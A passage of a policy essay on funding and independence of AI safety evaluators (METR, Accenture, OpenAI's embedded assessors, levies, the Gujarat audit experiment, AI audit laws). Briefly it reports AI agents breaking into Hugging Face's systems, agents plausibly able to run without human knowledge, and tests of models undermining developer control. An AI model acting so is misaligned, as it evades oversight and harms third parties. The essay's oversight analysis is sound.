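*dV* > *qR*.

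If *V* is $5 million and *d* is 20%, a critical report costs the evaluator $1 million on average. If *q* is 5% and *R* is $10 million, softening the report costs only $500,000 on average. The evaluator could soften it without lying, by moving a finding to an appendix or describing a serious weakness as an area for improvement.

There are few frontier model developers, so an evaluator has a lot to lose by displeasing one. A missed danger may not come to light for years, which weakens the risk to the evaluator's reputation. Many evaluators would report honestly anyway, but outsiders can't see their motives and have to treat a favourable report with some suspicion.

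### METR's rules on money

METR deals with the problem by taking no money from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. It used to be open to gifts from individual employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts came to less than half of its funding.

METR's donors include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. METR's public list of donors doesn't give amounts, so readers can't tell from it how much METR depends on any one donor.

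METR accepts free use of AI models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to its *Featured Research* page. Some free use is unavoidable, because an evaluator can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. But METR also uses the models for its own research and engineering. It would otherwise have to pay for that use, so the developers are giving it something of value, which they could withdraw.

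METR earns a small part of its income from its contract with the European AI Office, which it advises on assessing loss-of-control risks. The contract creates a different kind of possible conflict, because METR does embedded evaluations, in which an evaluator's staff work inside a developer, and might gain if European rules came to require them. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to advise the AI Office on such evaluations.

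METR also tells readers what it was allowed to see. When it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it listed the non-public material it had received, including a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each conclusion that depended on this material. Readers still can't check that evidence, but they know which conclusions require them to trust METR.

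Refusing developers' money makes hiring harder for evaluators. METR needs researchers who could work at a frontier developer, so it has to use donations to compete with developers' salaries.

### Accenture's contract with Anthropic

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is on very different terms. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Six days later, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would red-team its models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment (whether they behave as intended). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

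Anthropic pays Accenture directly. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic justifies this by the urgency of the work and says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The arrangement seems to conflict with Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators, which, as the French technology site Clubic points out, require an evaluator to have no stake in Anthropic and not to depend on it financially.

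Accenture is a large consultancy with many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic's fees. In the inequality above, *R* is large for Accenture because a scandal could damage its reputation with all those clients. But the people who write the reports work for Faculty, and their jobs and promotions may depend on Anthropic much more than Accenture's survival does.

Accenture also helps companies and governments deploy AI. Anthropic presents this as an advantage because Accenture knows how its clients use models in practice. But Accenture earns more when businesses feel confident enough to buy AI, so a damning report on a leading model could hurt its sales even if Anthropic paid it nothing.

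The contract is not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying it will use other evaluators and Accenture will work for other developers. This should help a little, because several evaluators at one company can contradict each other, and an evaluator with several clients depends less on each one.

### The evaluators' letter

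On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter on the terms that embedded evaluators should have. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They want all frontier developers to embed evaluators, on five conditions:

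- Evaluators should be independent and control what they write. No frontier developer should own or govern them or have other significant commercial business with them, and they should accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak to the developer's board without a filter. The developer may redact material only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety.
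- The developer should not retaliate over unflattering findings, by suing for example, and evaluators should have funding that would continue after such findings.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff.

The letter leaves evaluators free to accept developers' money. A flat fee, agreed beforehand and paid whatever the result, would satisfy the condition on payment. The condition on secure funding is harder to meet, because a flat fee this year doesn't protect an evaluator that hopes for another contract next year. A five-year contract that the developer couldn't cancel over a bad report would protect the evaluator better.

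Accenture's position under the letter depends on how much other business it does with Anthropic and what counts as "significant". Several signatories run organisations that evaluate AI, and a ban on other business would favour them over large consultancies. The rule could still be right, because a developer can use other contracts to reward or punish an evaluator.

### The dispute over publication

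Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that in private talks, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over publication. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

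The companies were worried about trade secrets, because an evaluator who learns how one developer trains its models might later work inside a rival. The parties discussed having the developer's employees watch evaluators, and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Either measure would make evaluators somewhat less independent. Staff are less likely to speak frankly to an evaluator when a colleague is watching, and an evaluator that can serve only one developer at a time has less other work to rely on if that developer drops it.

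Evaluators can also protect secrets by limiting who knows them. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model or which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename. But these precautions don't resolve what to publish, because details of how a company trained a model may be both valuable to its competitors and essential for judging whether the model is dangerous.

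Anthropic replied that Reuters' account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but with new evaluators it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports, but it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether the redactions were major. Reuters also saw a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. How much this restricts an evaluator depends on who decides what is confidential.

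OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessments in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time for the developer to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for a weakness that criminals could exploit, and security researchers commonly give software companies time for the same reason. There is less reason to delay a finding that a company ignored its own safety rules, because publishing it wouldn't help an attacker.

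### METR's place at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, under which METR covers its own costs. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture, though Clubic adds that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details when there is a strong enough case for it. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. METR's other researchers can't see the team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else.

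Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. The company can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

Limiting redactions to narrow categories makes it riskier for a developer to abuse them. Suppose that 5 reports in every 100 contain a redaction that hides a serious safety problem, and 75 others contain only redactions that protect trade secrets (again, invented figures). A redacted report then has about a 6% chance of hiding a serious problem, and readers will probably ignore the redactions. If stricter rules cut the 75 to 10, the chance rises to about 33%, and readers will start asking what was removed.

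METR is in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, has published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next. Anthropic says it may then give SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

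An evaluator's rights at Anthropic therefore seem to depend mainly on its record with the company. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. A company can reasonably check that a new evaluator can keep secrets before giving it wide access. But the company being assessed also decides which evaluators get more rights, so a new evaluator that wants them has a reason to avoid offending it. An outside body could make these decisions instead, judging new evaluators by how well they protect secrets and how good their tests are.

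On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research and development. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised concern in the field about AI systems that build more powerful successors by themselves, and that some people called for new regulation. This is an encouraging sign that METR can publish important findings, but it is a weak test of METR's independence because Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had already called for the industry to slow down. A report that contradicted Anthropic's public position would be a better test.

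### OpenAI's agreements in November

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Goodfire.

| Evaluator | Payment and other business | Subject of the assessment | Publication |
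|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Takes no money from AI companies | OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and its systems for monitoring models | Can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | No payment; OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Controls its report, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research | Sells AI monitoring software | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can redact evidence |
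| Goodfire | Sells interpretability tools | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually specific terms for the pilot, which lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Unresolved disputes over access or redactions can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

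The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because a developer's most capable models may be unreleased. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test such models. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR publicly concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* says that METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve the non-public evidence for release. An agreement can therefore protect confidential details without forbidding every public statement about unreleased models.

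Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

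Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), also allow it to publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, but Apollo can't find this in the records and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the pilot.

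Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to assessment, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. A possible takeover can influence an evaluator more than any fee, because its owners could make far more from a sale than from years of contracts. Goodfire's refusal is evidence that it values its independence, but conflict-of-interest rules should cover takeover offers as well as fees.

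#### Critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage the people with the most worrying things to say. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for an outside investigation until the company fired him, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly.

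Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say over much of what evaluators investigate and sets different terms for each. The article also notes OpenAI's admission that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed in October. However, METR will set its own priorities within the chosen training run.

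OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. In a public post quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said evaluators would receive source code, training data and intermediate versions of its models, depending on what each assessment needed. That is much more than outsiders usually see, but it isn't what Altman promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but objects that the arrangement falls well short of the original pledge.

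### The case for making developers pay

Frontier developers profit from their models and create the risks that evaluators look for. If donors pay for the testing, they cover a business cost for companies that, as Reuters notes, are seeking trillion-dollar valuations. The same donations could pay for things with no wealthy buyer, such as training for students. If developers paid, a model's price would also reflect more of the cost of releasing it responsibly.

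Fees can also grow with the amount of work. Suppose developers produce ten models a year that need thorough testing, the testing costs $2 million per model, and the number of models then doubles. Evaluators that charge per model receive another $20 million a year in fees. Donor-funded evaluators have to raise the extra money from donors, perhaps a year before they know how many models there will be.

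The Accenture agreement suggests how much money developers could bring in. If Anthropic and Accenture each spend $1 billion evenly over five years, together they will spend $400 million a year. That is about 70% of what the thirteen donors in Manifund's bulletin gave to all kinds of work in 2025, which was about $570 million. The companies' figure is an expectation and includes investment in building capacity, so not all of it will pay for assessments of Anthropic. Money on that scale would help evaluators match the salaries that developers offer.

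When a developer pays for testing voluntarily, it decides how much to buy. It has good reason to pay for tests that would prevent an embarrassing failure or help its engineers fix a bug, but less reason to pay for tests whose benefits go mostly to the public.

The conflict of interest arises because the developer can choose and dismiss the evaluator, but developers could be required to pay for evaluations without having these powers. For example, a levy on developers could fund evaluators that someone else appoints. Anthropic's long-term preference for pooled or government funding is consistent with this approach.

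### Conflicts that donors' money doesn't remove

An evaluator that takes no fees still needs the developer to grant it access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Donors may also give more to an evaluator because it has access that others lack. In the earlier inequality, *V* would then include those donations as well as the value of the research. A developer could reduce METR's income by denying it access, even though the developer has never paid METR.

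This pressure has already affected a report. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research to investigate. The researchers were meant to have two days on site, but stayed for six over three visits. They received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. There was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and Mother Jones quotes their warning that these agents have worse judgement than human researchers.

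METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the report in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. The two organisations say nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stand by their findings. But they say their decisions about what to write and redact were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. Although both were nonprofits and METR takes no money from developers, they had the same reason to be gentle as a consultancy that hopes for more work.

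The evaluators may have been right that a slightly softer report that preserves their access could do more good than a harsh one that leads every developer to investigate its own incidents in private. But readers have to take their word that they softened only the wording. A legal duty to admit investigators after a serious incident would remove the dilemma, because developers couldn't respond to a harsh report by keeping the next investigators out.

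Donors can have conflicts of interest too. As frontier developers approach stock-market listings, more of their current and former employees will have large fortunes in shares, and some of them want to fund AI safety. Suppose one of them holds $100 million of a developer's shares and plans to give half of it away. If a report lowers the share price by 10%, the holding loses $10 million, half of which would have gone to the causes the donor supports. Even if the donor never mentions this to an evaluator, the evaluator could work it out.

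METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees removes the most direct form of this conflict. But the ban's published wording doesn't obviously cover a former employee who has kept their shares, or an employee who gives to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR without being asked to. METR accepts money from pooled funds, including Longview Philanthropy's. An evaluator could close these gaps by asking its large donors, and the funds that support it, to disclose any substantial holdings in the companies it assesses. This would be simple for a foundation with a few investments but burdensome for a fund with thousands of contributors.

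The OpenAI Foundation, the second-largest funder in Manifund's table for 2026, controls OpenAI. A grant from the foundation would count as a donation, but it would give an evaluator of OpenAI much the same conflict of interest as a fee from the company.

AFP reports that some critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also doubt METR's independence because of its connections to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR and Anthropic both have roots in the AI safety movement, so their people may share assumptions and friends even if no money changes hands. A ban on donations can't solve this, but using evaluators from different backgrounds, as the open letter recommends, would help. This is an argument for including firms like Accenture alongside METR.

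Donors could push an evaluator in the opposite direction. Most people who fund AI safety believe that advanced AI could be very dangerous, and they may find alarming reports more useful than reassuring ones. An evaluator that repeatedly found nothing wrong might have trouble raising money, even if its tests were excellent. This bias would be easier to detect if donors agreed in advance to fund a fixed series of assessments and evaluators published every result.

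## Payment through a third party

A developer can pay for an assessment while a regulator, an independent fund or a government department chooses the evaluator and negotiates its fee. The developer may still influence the evaluator in other ways, or put pressure on the third party.

### Where the money goes and how influence returns

| Arrangement | Path of the money | Who chooses the evaluator | How a developer might regain influence |
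|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory levy | Developers pay a public body, which pays evaluators | The public body | Lobbying over the rate of the levy and the body's budget |
| Pooled industry fund | Developers contribute to a fund, which pays evaluators | The fund's managers | Places on the fund's board, or threats to stop contributing |
| Assignment by a regulator | The developer pays a fee that the regulator has fixed | The regulator | Offers of other contracts or jobs to the evaluator |
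| Government purchase | Developers pay taxes or fees, and a department buys assessments from its budget | The department | Lobbying over the budget and over what the contract covers |

A developer can't refuse to pay a levy without breaking the law, so a harsh report doesn't immediately put the evaluator's income at risk. That income is at risk when legislators review the rate, especially if one company supplies much of the money. If the largest developer pays 40% of a levy and persuades legislators to cap its share at 20% of the original total, evaluators lose a fifth of their income unless the other developers pay more.

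In the United States, a levy pays for the supervision of company auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can fine them. Listed companies and stockbrokers fund it through an annual fee, and the listed companies divide their part in proportion to their stock-market value. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal financial regulator, approves the budget and the fee. A company therefore can't withhold money from the PCAOB to punish it for criticising the company's auditor. But each company still hires and pays its own auditor, so the original conflict of interest remains.

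Developers could set up a pooled fund without waiting for a new law, but they could also leave it. A fund with six equal contributors loses a sixth of its income when one leaves, much like an evaluator that loses one of six clients. The fund still protects individual evaluators, because a developer can't withdraw money only from an evaluator that criticised it. Contributors could make the fund's income more secure by committing several years' money at once.

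If a regulator assigns the evaluator, the developer can still pay it directly, as long as the regulator also fixes the fee. Otherwise the developer could pay extra for a favourable report or too little to fund a thorough one. It is harder to stop the evaluator from hoping for other work from the developer. A consultancy that earns $2 million from an assigned assessment might want to sell the same developer $20 million of other services.

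When a government buys evaluations, the developers' money goes into a general budget before any of it reaches an evaluator. This separates developers from evaluators well, but it makes evaluators depend on politicians. The budget of CAISI, the US government's testing centre, stayed flat for three years while the industry grew rapidly. If the money comes from general taxation, developers also bear very little of the cost. A government that uses AI models, or wants its own country's developers to succeed, may prefer a reassuring report even if no developer pressures it.

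Developers still control access to their models and staff under all four arrangements, so whoever pays the evaluator also needs the power to demand cooperation.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence comes from industrial plants in Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid. The researchers knew of no earlier reform anywhere, including Sarbanes-Oxley, that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

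Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had needed a yearly audit from a firm they hired and paid themselves. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify dishonest auditors. Yet the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), but plants reported paying an average of 24,000, and some people said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

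The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 2009 and 2010, a randomly chosen half of them came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
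- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. Back-checkers visited a sample of these plants and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they probably aroused less suspicion than very low ones would have. The new rules reduced the rate of false readings by 23 percentage points, to about 6%.

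Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the rules, not from better firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured the plants' actual emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, and the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions the most. These plants had the most to fear from an honest auditor because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as disconnecting a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. An honest report about an AI model would probably have less effect if nobody could penalise the developer for the findings.

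#### What the trial can't separate

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. They have some non-randomized evidence that the accuracy bonuses helped by themselves.

The inequality from the previous section, *dV* > *qR*, shows why the parts are hard to separate. In the example there, honesty cost the evaluator $1 million on average and softening the report cost it $500,000. If a regulator assigned evaluators at random, *d* would fall to zero and softening would gain nothing. If the developer still chose the evaluator, but somebody repeated a fifth of the tests and a repeat always exposed a softened finding, the chance of exposure, *q*, would rise from 5% to 24%. Softening would then cost $2.4 million on average, so this change would also be enough by itself to make honesty the less expensive choice.

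Duflo and colleagues think that in practice each change depended on the others. A plant could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody checked the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

Copying this in AI safety would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, whereas few organisations can assess a frontier model. A second evaluator could rerun an automated test on the same version of a model, perhaps more reliably than an engineer can repeat a pollution reading ten days later. A month of interviews with a developer's staff would be harder to repeat. The researchers also raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the trial doesn't show how plants would have responded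 to a levy. Frontier developers might fight a levy in the legislature or in court.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit-rating agencies offer a way to test the effect of who pays, separately from other factors. A rating is an agency's estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors once paid for the ratings, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

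*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay large fees or had the most to gain from a better rating.

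The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. It lowered a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars and implies a typical bond of about $50 million. This is a much smaller distortion than the false readings in Gujarat. The evidence also comes from one switch by one company, S&P, which may have changed in other ways around the same time. Using Moody's as the benchmark rules out changes that affected all bond ratings as the cause, but not other changes inside S&P.

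Issuer payment could make ratings better as well as higher. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that after rating agencies began charging issuers, they became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to agencies that investors paid. One possible reason is that issuers tell more to an agency they have hired. Similarly, an AI developer may be franker with an evaluator it chose than with one a regulator sent, so the chosen evaluator's report could be both more lenient and better informed.

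Payment by the people who use a report doesn't guarantee honesty. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports preliminary evidence that rating agencies paid by investors bias their ratings towards the positions those investors already hold. The bias is smaller when the rated company has more sophisticated investors, who scrutinise the ratings. Similarly, businesses that have already built products on an AI model might not want to pay for bad news about it.

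### A proposal for an AI assessment fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, July 2025) proposes that frontier developers pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. The plan is modeled on TÜV, the German system of independent technical inspection. TÜV began after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers.

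Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Contributions would grow as developers spent more, and donors could add to them.

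The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. An independent nonprofit would then run the new fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum standards for assessors, including red-teaming experience and good internal security. Assessors would rotate between developers after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

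The plan would remove the assessment fee from the developer's control, but developers could still influence assessors in several ways. They would probably shape the fund's first rules, since they would supply its first money. An assessor could also sell a developer other services, so the fund would need a rule against such work. Koivula and Tlaie themselves cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Rotating assessors wouldn't be enough by itself, because Gujarat already limited auditors to three years at a plant and still got false reports.

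Another weakness of a voluntary fund is that it has few sanctions to impose. Koivula and Tlaie want sanctions for companies that retaliate against assessors, but a developer expelled from the fund would save up to $50 million a year.

Capital spending is also an awkward basis for contributions. A developer that rents its computing power may have little capital spending, even if its models are among the most capable. A charge on the computing power used in training would treat owners and renters of data centres more equally.

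Koivula and Tlaie also hope that insurers will eventually charge companies less if they undergo credible assessments, which would give developers a commercial reason to pay for the assessments. They admit this will be difficult because AI could harm people in many countries at once, and they think it would require strong liability laws.

### How large a levy would have to be

Suppose that six developers each release two models a year that need a thorough assessment, and that each assessment costs $2 million. (This is an assumed price, as the real cost depends heavily on what the evaluator examines.) The assessments then cost

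6 × 2 × $2 million = $24 million a year.

Back-checking a fifth of them at the same price, as the Gujarat trial did with its readings, adds $4.8 million. Another 10% for administration brings the total to about $31.7 million, or $5.3 million per developer if they share it equally. That share would equal 0.028% of capital spending for a developer that spends $19 billion, and 0.005% for one that spends $100 billion.

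Koivula and Tlaie's rate would raise $60 million to $300 million from six developers, roughly two to nine times what this levy needs. The extra money could pay for more thorough assessments. If each assessment cost $10 million, the levy would have to raise $158 million. Embedded evaluation on the scale of Anthropic's agreement with Accenture would cost about $400 million a year. The cost of ordinary model testing is therefore a poor argument against a levy, but legislators would have to decide early how much embedded evaluation it should cover.

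### Laws that create customers for auditors

A legal duty can lead a developer to pay for an audit it wouldn't otherwise buy. In the earlier notation, a developer that expects a penalty of *F* for skipping the audit buys it when *b* + *F* ≥ *c*, rather than only when *b* ≥ *c*. The law can do this without changing who chooses the auditor, and existing laws mostly leave that choice unchanged.

| Law | Must developers have an audit? | Who selects the auditor | Who pays the auditor |
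|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, large ones every year from 2028 | The developer | The developer |
| California SB 813 | No | A company that wants an assessment | That company |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Normally the client | Normally the client |
| EU Code of Practice | In some cases, if they sign the code | The developer | Normally the developer |

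#### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The House passed it by 110 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to retain an independent auditor every year from January 2028 if they have annual revenues above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company may pay its auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

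These rules forbid a bonus for a clean report, but they don't stop a developer from choosing a more lenient auditor the next year. The Act also doesn't limit how many years the same auditor can serve or define a "financial interest". If the term covers only shares, a consultancy could audit a developer that is also one of its biggest clients. In these respects, Illinois has adopted the system that Gujarat had before the trial, except that Gujarat limited the same auditor to three years.

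The Act seems to give readers more help than the Gujarat system did. The auditor must disclose its methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report and send a copy to the state, but may first redact trade secrets and material that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. State officials who ask for the report might also receive only a redacted copy, so they may be unable to check whether the redactions were justified.

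The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed the Act and its own safety framework, a document that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The auditor doesn't have to test the models. But the framework has to cover the use of outside assessors. A developer that promises outside tests in its framework will probably buy some, and the auditor can check that they took place.

The penalties are modest for companies of this size. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Suppose a thorough audit costs $2 million and is worth only $500,000 to a developer. Avoiding the maximum first penalty would raise the audit's value to $1.5 million, so a developer considering only money would still skip it. The audit would be worth buying after a first violation, when avoiding the larger penalty would raise its value to $3.5 million.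 Few developers would openly break a safety law to save $500,000, however. They would more likely look for a cheap audit, as the plants in Gujarat did.

Illinois charges each large developer a share of what it costs the state's emergency management agency to administer the Act, but the money doesn't go to auditors. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that New York's law has a similar charge but requires no audits. Like the PCAOB's fee, these charges pay for supervisors and leave companies in charge of their own compliance.

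#### California

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide by January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary. The statute, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations accept "reasonable market rates" from the companies they assess, but not payment that depends on the results. They must also report changes in their funding that bear on their independence.

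A company might still buy an assessment to protect itself in court. SB 813 makes an audit under a recognised standard relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The value of this protection, *b* in the inequality above, depends on how likely lawsuits are. A developer that wants the protection would want an audit that a judge finds convincing, which gives it some reason to avoid the most lenient auditors.

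AB 1405 requires the state to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits that AB 1405 covers (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. Auditors pay annual fees that fund the system, and they will probably pass these on to their clients.

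An auditor may not seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in its audit. An earlier version of the bill would have extended this ban for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, an auditor can apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends, so the prospect of employment can still make the report more lenient.

These laws may matter more later. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". If California later requires audits, it will already have a register of auditors.

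#### The European Union

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Koivula and Tlaie point out that the code requires independent assessments in certain situations. This creates some demand for assessments among developers that sign. These developers appoint the outside evaluators themselves, and the code doesn't set up a common fund to pay the evaluators, which is one reason Koivula and Tlaie wanted to create one.

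#### Moving from a required audit to an assigned one

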